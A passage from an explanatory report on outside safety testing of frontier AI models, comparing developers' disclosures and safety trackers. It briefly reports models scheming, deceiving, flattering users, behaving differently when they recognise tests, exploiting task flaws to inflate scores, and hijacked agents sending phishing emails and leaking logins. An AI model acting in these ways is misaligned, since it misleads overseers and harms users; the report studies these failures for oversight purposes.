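| Persuasion | Not reported | Outside contribution |
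| Social and user harms | Internal only | Internal only |

### What xAI told a survey, and what Microsoft found

xAI described more outside testing of Grok 4 to the Future of Life Institute than it did in the card. In reply to the institute's survey, the company said that it had commissioned outside tests and that the testers had finished before Grok 4 was in broad use inside xAI. The longest access lasted more than five weeks, and the highest level was a helpful-only or base model without filters. xAI also said it released the same version that it had used for the final round of safety tests.

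As reported, these terms are better than those OpenAI's testers had for GPT-5. But xAI did not name the testers, and the published account of its reply does not list the domains they covered. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a five-week test covered hacking or biology, for example. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still advised xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4.

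Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, found the model less aligned than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way. Its *Grok 4* page for customers of the Azure cloud service reports a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests.

xAI, by contrast, reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even under jailbreaks. One possible explanation is the system prompt. xAI got its low figures with its refusal policy written into the prompt, and says this greatly reduced the number of harmful answers. A business that runs Grok 4 with a different prompt may get different results. Microsoft gives no scores in its short statement, so this remains a guess.

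### The error in xAI's refusal tests

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) disclosed a mistake in the company's earlier cards. xAI had translated its harmful requests into several languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Russian, as the Grok 4 card described, but because of a faulty setting it had scored only the English ones. On the full multilingual set, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it did not. xAI warns that these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

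xAI deserves credit for publishing the correction. The error is also the kind that an outside reviewer might catch by rerunning a developer's tests. xAI does not mention any outside test of Grok 4.1.

The same card includes other results that an outside tester could have looked into. On MASK, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was dishonest 49% of the time, compared with 43% for Grok 4. Its rate of sycophancy, measured by whether it adopts a user's wrong answer, rose from 7% to 19%. xAI writes that its training reduced both behaviours. That could be true if Grok 4.1 scored even worse before the training, but xAI does not publish those scores or discuss why Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4.

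### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, in January 2025. When the Future of Life Institute compared developers that July, it found no safety evaluations in R1's 22-page technical report. In its next review, covering evidence up to 8 November, the institute found no mention of outside safety tests before the release of either R1 or Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba's cloud division.

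These entries are weak evidence that no outsider tested the models. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered the survey, so the institute could review only public material. Tests done for a Chinese regulator or a corporate customer might be described only in Chinese-language documents, or not publicly at all. The appropriate grade for both models is "not reported", and it applies only to the material the institute reviewed.

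Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, did answer, and reported that for GLM-4.6 it worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) on evaluations of "general safety issues". CAICT is a research body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

Z.ai also said in its reply that outside evaluations of situational awareness, scheming and offensive hacking took place before broad use inside the company. It is unclear whether CAICT or another organisation ran them. If the reply is accurate, outsiders tested GLM-4.6 in at least two of the seven domains, misalignment and cyber. The institute records no findings from these evaluations, so they would get at most the grade for an outside test without a reported result.

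Z.ai gave its testers unusual freedom. They could use a helpful-only or base model with unlimited queries, and could publish after the release without the company's approval. Anthropic and xAI reserved the right to review their testers' publications.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, the US government's institute published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the institute used 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

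| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Hacking and software engineering | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model |
| Agent hijacking | Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models |
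| Political narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The institute used R1-0528 for the two security comparisons because it was DeepSeek's most secure model. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

NIST presents DeepSeek's lower hacking score as a weakness. The score is also mildly reassuring about misuse, since a model that solves fewer hacking tasks is probably less useful to an attacker.

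The jailbreak figures show the widest gap, but the hijacking result may matter more for an open-weight model. Someone who wants forbidden answers can download such a model and remove its safeguards, so resistance to jailbreaks provides limited protection. The victim of a hijacked agent is the person or business running it, who has good reason to keep the protections in place. The size of that risk is hard to judge from a ratio alone, because twelve times the success rate against American models would be 12% for DeepSeek if the American rate were 1%, and 60% if it were 5%.

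The test of political narratives fits none of the seven domains well. It is closest to persuasion, but it measured what the models wrote, not whether readers believed it. NIST lists no findings on biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or on misalignment.

The institute had no commercial interest in DeepSeek, but it was not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes the institute, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The choice of subjects and the wording therefore warrant some caution. The largest gaps are harder to dismiss because other researchers can download the same DeepSeek models and rerun the public benchmarks.

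### Why an uncommissioned test counts differently

The grades describe how far a developer let outsiders examine a model before release and what it then told the public. CAISI's evaluation does not change DeepSeek's grades because it took place eight months after release and was not a disclosure by DeepSeek.

A test that the developer arranges and one that it does not also tend to produce different evidence.

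| | Commissioned, before release | Uncommissioned, after release |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer usually agrees the scope | The tester chooses |
| Access | Can include helpful-only versions, written reasoning and answers from staff | The public product, or the weights if they are open |
| Effect on the release | The developer can fix, delay or cancel | None, although users and later models may benefit |
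| Publication | Often requires the developer's review | The tester decides |

Open weights make the second kind of test much stronger. While an outsider studying GPT-5 after its release has to use OpenAI's service, with its filters and usage rules, one with DeepSeek's weights can run the model privately, retrain it to stop refusing, and inspect its internal workings. Some testers of closed models don't get that much access even under contract.

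However, finding a problem after release is less useful when a model's weights are open. DeepSeek can publish a safer model, but it cannot alter the copies people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can change the safeguards on a closed model for every user at once. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The case for outside testing before release is therefore stronger for open-weight models.

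Microsoft's test of Grok 4 falls between the two kinds because Microsoft has a business relationship with xAI but published the result on its own page, and xAI's card does not mention it.

CAISI later tested other Chinese models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST. NIST reports that CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Of these, only hacking is among the seven risk domains.

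The institute's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, also from 2026, did cover biology. NIST reports that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models, but that the model appeared potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models.

### Meta and xAI in 2026

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, published with the model that succeeded Llama 4, names Apollo Research as an outside tester for misalignment. Meta had not reported an outside test in this domain before. Meta reports that Apollo found a higher rate of evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than it had seen in any other model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as a test of its alignment and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta then found evidence that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20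 evaluations, but says none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch.

xAI has expanded its outside testing but still withholds most of the testers' names. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, it says outside evaluators tested an early version's refusals, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and audited it for deception and scheming. It attributes no results to them.

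xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, thanks 14 evaluation partners by name. Nearly all of them measured how well the model did at coding, engineering or office work. Scale AI is the exception, having tested refusals of radiological and nuclear requests, on which Grok 4.6 was 97.9% accurate. xAI also gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version to test for hacking and reports that they "corroborated" its own results, but it does not identify them.

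xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) summarises tests that LatchBio ran after Grok 4.6's release. LatchBio gave the model ordinary biology tasks and 46 tasks with a hazard hidden in the data or in mislabelled files. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the hazardous tasks and completed 64.8% of the ordinary ones, and was the only model tested to exceed 50% on both. It had refused 100% of dangerous biology requests in xAI's own tests for the card, but LatchBio's tasks were harder to recognise as dangerous.

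## How AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index score outside testing

Three public trackers rated AI developers' safety practices in 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman ran the website AI Lab Watch, which scored companies on what they did to prevent catastrophes. SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, scores companies' published safety policies. The Future of Life Institute collects evidence about each company for its AI Safety Index and has a panel of outside experts grade it.

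None of the three gives a company separate scores for outside testing in each risk domain, so a reader cannot tell from the scores whether, for example, outsiders tested a model for hacking but not for biological weapons.

| | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | Companies' actions to prevent catastrophic risks | Commitments in written safety frameworks | Safety practices in six areas |
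| Evidence | Public information | The text of the frameworks | Public information and a survey of the companies |
| Weights | Fixed | Fixed | Each expert decides within an area; the six areas count equally |
| Outside testing | No category of its own | Credit for promising it | One of six indicators in the Risk Assessment area |

### AI Lab Watch: the 2024 finding

In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. The Claude model METR tested was at most an unfinished version of Claude 2. Stein-Perlman rejected the belief, held by many people working on AI safety in early 2024, that METR routinely received models before their release. On its homepage, METR described the earlier tests as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements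 with companies.

Stein-Perlman did not accept outside red teaming as a substitute for outside evaluation, so he did not count the work of the dozens of experts who had probed GPT-4 as evaluation. In red teaming, several experts might each spend about ten hours trying to get dangerous output from a model, whereas in an evaluation a specialist team runs standardised tests that it may have spent 10,000 hours developing.

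| Company | Evidence in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro with unnamed groups, apparently including UK AISI, but kept the safety training in place and did not allow fine-tuning |
| OpenAI | No current outside evaluations; its Preparedness Framework promised audits of its own tests, but no outside tests before release |
| Anthropic | METR's 2023 test, and red teaming by outside experts on CBRN weapons |
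| Meta | Outside red teaming on CBRN weapons and explosives |
| Microsoft | Still building up its capacity for outside red teaming |

He later corrected the entry for Google, adding the outside tests of Gemini 1.5 Pro after a reader pointed out that he had left them out. The correction did not affect his criticism of Google's terms. He argued that evaluators need more access than ordinary users, because if they still can't find a dangerous ability, that is better evidence that users won't find it either. Even when Google's testers could turn off filters, the model was still trained to refuse.

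According to a commenter on the post, an employee at one of the companies had called outside evaluators "very slow" and said the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. This account is anonymous and second-hand, but the objection is plausible because METR's score for o1 later depended heavily on how well METR had adapted its software to the model. However, Stein-Perlman pointed out in 2025 that outside evaluations sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the company's own do. In those cases, outsiders add information even if they are slower.

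Stein-Perlman's 2024 finding was soon out of date. In August 2024, OpenAI included METR's and Apollo's results in the GPT-4o card, and the US institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The post is good evidence of a gap between mid-2023 and mid-2024, but not of how companies behaved afterwards.

### AI Lab Watch: the 2025 scorecard

Stein-Perlman rebuilt his scorecard in May 2025. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave these scores to the three highest-rated companies that July.

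| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
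| **Weighted score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

The scorecard has no category for outside testing. Its categories for scheming and misuse score what a company does to prevent those harms, not who tested for them. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman said he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

Stein-Perlman's later writing focused more on how companies interpret test results. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their results showed that a model was safe, especially in biology and hacking. More outside testing alone would not fix this, since a company can misinterpret an outsider's result as easily as its own.

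Stein-Perlman announced on the site that he had stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else.

### SaferAI: scores for written promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

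Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

One SaferAI criterion covers third-party vetting of evaluation protocols, in which outsiders check how a company plans to test its models. The Frontier Model Forum calls a similar process confirmation. SaferAI gives credit for a commitment to this vetting in the company's framework, even if no outsider has done it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

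SaferAI had already used the same four-part structure in earlier ratings, which the Future of Life Institute imported into the July 2025 edition of its Index. The July criteria, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduces them, include open-ended red teaming by third parties, in which outsiders look for risks that the company has not thought of. This item makes up 30% of a subsection worth 20% of risk identification, which is itself worth 25% of the total:

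0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.015

The item therefore accounts for 1.5% of a company's overall score. OpenAI scored 3% on it, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero. Yet outsiders tested both Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the first half of 2025. Under SaferAI's method, a zero doesn't mean that a company had no outside testing, because a company can arrange outside tests without having promised an open-ended search for unknown risks.

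Written promises still matter because they can become enforceable. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A firm promise of outside testing would give a regulator something to check. But many of the frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise.

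### The AI Safety Index: evidence and expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Its Risk Assessment area has three indicators for a company's own tests and three for outside scrutiny:

- **Independent review of safety evaluations:** outside experts check the company's own tests and its interpretation of them.
- **Pre-deployment external safety testing:** unaffiliated evaluators test the model before release.
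- **Bug bounties:** the company rewards people who report weaknesses in how its models behave.

In July, the institute found no independent review at any of the seven companies. When it assesses testing before release, it considers how comprehensive the tests were, how much access the testers had, and whether they could publish freely. It excludes collaborative testing, so outside contributions to a company's own evaluation should not count.

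Institute staff compile the evidence, and each expert then gives a company one letter grade for Risk Assessment as a whole. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. If they weighted all six indicators equally, testing before release would determine one sixth of the Risk Assessment grade and about 3% of the overall grade. The real proportion is unknown and may differ between experts.

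The institute also asks companies six survey questions about outside testing, covering payment, the level and length of access, permission to publish, limits on queries, and whether the company keeps a record of the queries. OpenAI's July answers about o3 and o4-mini described much the same terms for access and publication as it later gave for GPT-5. Testers could also send more queries than ordinary customers, up to a limit, and OpenAI would, on request, keep no record of them if this was technically feasible.

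Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered the July survey. The experts thought the outside tests at OpenAI and Anthropic gave limited assurance because the testers had to sign non-disclosure agreements. One expert had very low confidence that companies would detect dangerous capabilities in time, and said the small investment in outside evaluations lowered that confidence further.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also answered the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The experts advised Anthropic to involve "credibly independent" evaluators, and Google to make sure its evaluators were not "selectively chosen and compensated for". The advice to Google identifies a real conflict of interest, but someone has to pay commercial testers, and the experts did not name another source of money in their published recommendation.

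In December, the Future of Life Institute also compared its evidence with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code also requires companies to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources, which is a better standard than a letter grade for judging the terms of a test.

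The institute published another edition in July 2026. The table shows how the three leading companies' Risk Assessment grades changed.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Experts | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | C+ |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing", but OpenAI's grade had fallen since December and was the same letter as the other two companies received. The institute kept six survey questions on outside testing, but Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not reply, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. xAI had answered both surveys in 2025, so readers lost one of the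 few sources on its outside tests.

### Why page counts are a poor measure of coverage

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted how many pages each company's card devoted to outside evaluations.

| Card | Total pages | Pages on outside evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 122 | 2 | 1.6% |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 5 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 17 | 0.5 | 3% |

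OpenAI reported more about its outside testers than Anthropic did, but these page counts are a poor measure of how many domains the testers covered. Three of OpenAI's five pages are an appendix on Apollo's tests for scheming, while Pattern Labs' work on three kinds of hacking takes less than a page. In Anthropic's card, a few lines on the US and UK institutes cover CBRN weapons, hacking and autonomy, while Apollo's findings on misalignment take a whole page.

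The count also depends on how the institute classifies a test. It listed Deloitte's red teaming of Opus 4 among Anthropic's own biology evaluations, so those pages did not count as outside work. The share for outside evaluations also falls whenever a developer writes more about its own tests. Anthropic's card includes a long internal alignment assessment, and deleting it would have raised the share without any additional outside testing.

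The half page on Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from the preview's model card. In December, the institute cited three pages of Google's later technical report as evidence of outside tests of the same model. Its July entry mentioned only CBRN risks, while its December entry listed autonomous systems, cyber, CBRN and societal risks. The list grew because Google had disclosed more by then, so the July edition is a poor guide to which domains outsiders tested.

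### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Index and in its card

Readers can compare the December Index entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly with Anthropic's system card. The table covers the domains where the card describes dangerous-capability or alignment tests that outsiders might have run.

| Risk domain | Anthropic's card | Index entry on outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Outside contribution: SecureBio's virology questions and DNA-screening test | None listed |
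| Cyber | Outside contribution: challenges named after Irregular | None listed |
| Autonomy and AI research | No outside test labelled | None listed |
| Misalignment | Outside tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research | Outside tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research |

The Index lists only domains that appear in the card, including every one in which Anthropic labels a test as external. It leaves out the contributions to biology and hacking, as its rule against counting collaborative work requires.

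The Future of Life Institute's entry adds some information about test conditions, such as Anthropic's statement that outside evaluators use settings under which it does not store their queries. The entry omits what UK AISI and Apollo found, including the most important result, that both had noticed the model recognising tests. It is therefore a good record of who tested the model and for what, but it cannot show whether Anthropic published a finding.

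Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade rose from C+ to B between the two editions, even though outsiders had tested the newer model in fewer domains. In July, the institute listed outside tests of Claude Opus 4 for CBRN weapons, hacking, autonomy and sabotage. For Sonnet 4.5, it listed only misalignment.

The higher grade does not measure how many domains outside testers covered. The experts may still have had good reasons for it. Half of the indicators concern a company's own tests, the panel had changed, and Anthropic had answered the survey for the first time since the institute shortened it.

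### Where the trackers disagree

The trackers are most comparable in July 2025, when all three had scores related to how companies identify or assess risks. The SaferAI column shows scores for risk identification, one of the four parts of SaferAI's ratings.

| Company | AI Lab Watch: risk assessment | SaferAI: risk identification | AI Safety Index: Risk Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 28% | C+ |
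| OpenAI | 32% | 27% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 29% | 17% | C- |
| Meta | 1% | 33% | D |
| xAI | 1% | 5% | F |

The percentages are not on a common scale, so only the order of the companies is comparable. The ratings differ most clearly for Meta. SaferAI ranked it first, AI Lab Watch scored it close to zero, and the Index's experts gave it a D.

The scores differ because SaferAI assessed Meta's plans, while AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index assessed what it had done. Meta scored only 13% for its coverage of known risks and zero for open-ended red teaming. Nearly all of its points for risk identification must therefore have come from the remaining part, how a company works out the steps by which a model could cause harm. The scores are compatible because Meta could describe those steps well in its framework and still publish almost nothing about its tests of Llama 4.

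OpenAI and Google DeepMind also change places in the overall rankings. AI Lab Watch put Google ahead, 21% to 17%, while the July Index put OpenAI ahead, 2.10 to 1.76. But both trackers rated OpenAI higher on risk assessment. Google's lead on AI Lab Watch came largely from its support for safety research, so it is not evidence that Google's models had more outside testing.

All three trackers ranked Anthropic first overall in 2025, but they did not reach that result independently. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index used SaferAI's ratings as its evidence on safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research as part of its evidence on existential safety.

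## Why coverage differed between domains, and what the tests could show

Developers rarely explain why outsiders tested a model for one kind of harm but not another, so readers must infer the reasons from the pattern of tests. Four explanations are plausible, and each predicts something different about the cards.

| Explanation | What the cards should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Specialist testers exist for some domains only | The same few names recur across developers, and domains without a specialist have no outside tests |
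| Some of the knowledge is classified | Governments test the secret subjects, and the cards give no findings |
| Developers ask for tests in the categories their frameworks track | Outside tests start when a framework adds a category and stop when it drops one |
| Developers avoid scrutiny that might embarrass them | Outside tests are missing where a model would do badly, and unfavourable findings are absent |

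### The supply of specialist testers

The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can run rigorous and secure assessments, and that few experts know both a risk domain and how to draw out a model's abilities. The cards fit this description. Apollo Research tested misalignment for OpenAI, Anthropic and, in 2026, Meta. METR did most of the named work on autonomy outside government, and SecureBio's virology questions appear in reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. No organisation has a similar role in testing persuasion.

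A shortage of qualified testers cannot explain gaps in domains where such testers were already working with the developer. Anthropic labelled no biology or hacking test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as external, although it used SecureBio's questions in its own tests. METR tested GPT-5 for the ability to automate AI research, but the GPT-5.5 card has only internal tests of this. A shortage is an even weaker explanation for gaps in social and user harms. Many clinicians, child-protection specialists and bias researchers could test for these harms, and OpenAI had recruited experts in fairness and healthcare as early as GPT-4.

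The supply of testers also depends on demand from developers. An organisation will struggle to build a team for a domain that no company asks it to test, and the Forum lists sustainable funding among the field's remaining needs. Low demand may therefore partly explain the lack of a specialist in persuasion.

### Classified knowledge

Secrecy best explains Anthropic's nuclear work, in which a US government agency tests Claude and Anthropic publishes no results. But OpenAI published its specialists' ratings of o1 without using classified information, and Google published its unnamed testers' findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Classification limits how thorough a nuclear risk test can be, but the test can still be useful. Classification also does not explain why OpenAI listed no nuclear tester for GPT-5, when two government institutes were already testing the model for biological and chemical risks.

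Secrecy has had a clearer effect on what testers publish. The UK institute tested biology for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 and withheld its findings both times, even though much of the science is public. A domain can therefore have few published results even when outside experts have tested it.

### Tracked categories

A developer with a safety framework has a practical reason to commission a test, because it has to decide whether its model has crossed a threshold. The Forum says outside assessments are particularly valuable when a model is near a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that planning determines which impacts an organisation emphasises and which tools it uses.

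OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as persuasion, when it changed its framework in April 2025, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Outside specialists had rated o1's conversations about nuclear weapons in 2024, but no outside nuclear work appears in the accounts of GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. Persuasion fits this pattern less well, because no outsider tested o1 for it even though OpenAI then tracked it and rated the model medium risk.

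Outsiders also tested for harms that developers did not track. Apollo tested o1 for scheming and Microsoft tested GPT-5 for psychosocial harms, neither of which OpenAI tracked. Google had outside groups test Gemini 2.5 Pro for radicalisation, which was not in its framework. Google did track machine learning research, but the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro includes no outside test of that ability. The report on GPT-5.5 likewise includes no outside test of AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tracked.

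### Fear of embarrassment

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published unfavorable findings from outside testers, so developers were not simply hiding bad results. OpenAI published Apollo's finding that o1 schemed in some test scenarios, Anthropic included Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Google reported its testers' finding of strategic deception in Gemini 3 Pro.

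A subtler version of this explanation is harder to dismiss, because developers choose which domains outsiders test and control much of what the public learns. OpenAI's testers, for example, need its approval to publish work done before release. A company could be candid about one domain and never commission a test in another. It may also be more willing to publish that its model schemed in an artificial scenario than that its chatbot harmed a distressed teenager, which would probably be more embarrassing and could lead to lawsuits. This could explain the shortage of independent tests of social and user harms, but the shortage could equally exist because most frameworks do not track these harms.

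Evidence that a developer had blocked a tester from publishing, or had refused a test because it feared the result, would support this explanation. The cards contain no such evidence, but a tester bound by a confidentiality agreement might not be able to disclose it.

Frameworks and the supply of testers together explain most of the pattern, but not why the GPT-5.5 card has no outside test of AI research. OpenAI's own tests mostly used private code and records, so confidentiality may have been the obstacle.

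### Why the same grade can hide different depths

Two domains in the same card can both get the top grade even if outsiders examined one far more closely than the other, because the grades do not reflect a tester's access or method.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) illustrates both differences. OpenAI says it gives testers a model's reasoning traces when they need them to assess deception, deliberate underperformance or awareness of being tested, and that METR and Apollo have used this access since GPT-5. The playbook does not mention the same access for testers of hacking or biology risks. If those testers saw only the model's actions and answers, they had less evidence about why the model failed a task.

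Testing methods are also more settled for hacking than for misalignment. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model either finds the hidden data or does not. Misalignment tests have no comparable measure of success, and OpenAI's playbook does not settle how outsiders should run them. Readers can therefore interpret Pattern Labs' hacking results for GPT-5 with more confidence than Apollo's misalignment findings, even if both receive the same grade.

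### Three aspects of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three aspects: what testers can do with the model, what information they receive about it, and how long they have. They define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and each level includes everything in the one below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning; use helpful-only versions; switch filters off | Fine-tune the model on the tester's own data; see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | View and change its internal workings; inspect the filters directly |
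| Information | The system prompt, topics covered in training, details of safeguards, and statements about the developer's own results | The developer's test methods and the settings used to run the model | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Possible use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the test results |

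AL1 is black-box access, AL2 is grey-box and AL3 is white-box. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model, but they think developers can already provide grey-box access.

Many of the tests in the cards did not reach AL1, which requires 20 business days (four weeks) of access. The longest access any tester had to GPT-5 was two to three weeks, and Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups testing Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had enough time, but Google's account does not mention a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues believed that no developer had given testers more than 20 business days. xAI says one tester had access to Grok 4 for more than five weeks, which would be an exception if accurate.

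More time cannot always make up for less access to the model. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A tester who can only send prompts may never guess the trigger, even with full details of the training data. Access also cannot always make up for a lack of time, since a tester with only a week can make little use of thousands of pages of internal documents.

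Developers have reasons to limit access. A tester who can see the model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and a leaked helpful-only model could help criminals. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting what each tester can see and appointing one person to coordinate the work.

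### How limited access produces false negatives

A false negative occurs when a model has a dangerous ability but the test fails to detect it. Limited access makes false negatives more likely.

Testers may miss a dangerous ability because they try too few prompts. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one of every 1,000 attempts, because most ways of asking do not work. If attempts are independent, a tester who makes *n* of them has a 0.999^*n* chance of missing the ability, which is about 61% for 500 attempts and 5% for 3,000. After release, millions of users may make far more attempts. With AL2 access, a tester can examine the probabilities behind an answer and may notice that a dangerous answer was possible even if none appeared.

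A tester who cannot see the developer's system prompt may also take a useless answer as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge, when instructions in the prompt restricted what it could say.

A test can also understate what a model can do if it allows too few tokens, the units of text that models process. OpenAI reports that the UK institute improved models' performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59% by raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so the result was a lower bound on what the models could do. Results also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the software condensed earlier work to keep the important details available.

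A short deadline makes all these problems harder to fix. Charnock and colleagues say that testers given three weeks or less usually find only obvious weaknesses.

More thorough testing can also correct overestimates of a model's ability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then checked the successful attempts and found that the model had exploited flaws in some tasks instead of doing the work. Excluding those successes reduced the estimate to about six hours.

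### What developers and testers leave out of their reports

Readers can allow for limited access only if they know about it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023–2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. It scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine items, such as the testers' identity, their access and the limitations of the test. The average score was 0.86.

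| Information | Reports that included it |
|---|---|
| Testers' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| Resources available to testers, such as model access, computing power and time | 7 of 20 |
| How the organisation chose testers, conflicts of interest, or contract terms | 3 of 20 |
| Conditions under which the result would be out of date | 0 of 20 |

Even the three reports in the third row mostly described contracts with people who took the tests for comparison with the model, not with the testers. Staufer and colleagues measured how much the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were. Their scale is coarse and their sample is small, but the missing information is what readers need to judge an outside test's independence.

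The US and UK institutes' joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each averaged about 1.2, while OpenAI's o1 card averaged 0.89. The technical report on Gemini 1.5 scored highest, at 1.44, although Google did not name its outside testers. Staufer and colleagues accept anonymous summaries of testers' backgrounds, so Google could disclose more about its testers' experience and ties without naming them.

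Staufer and colleagues also reviewed 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Only eight called for reports to disclose information about the integrity of the process, such as conflicts of interest, and only two called for details of testers' access and resources. In ten interviews, experts said that report authors often omit details of the testers because they are short of time or think the technical description is enough.

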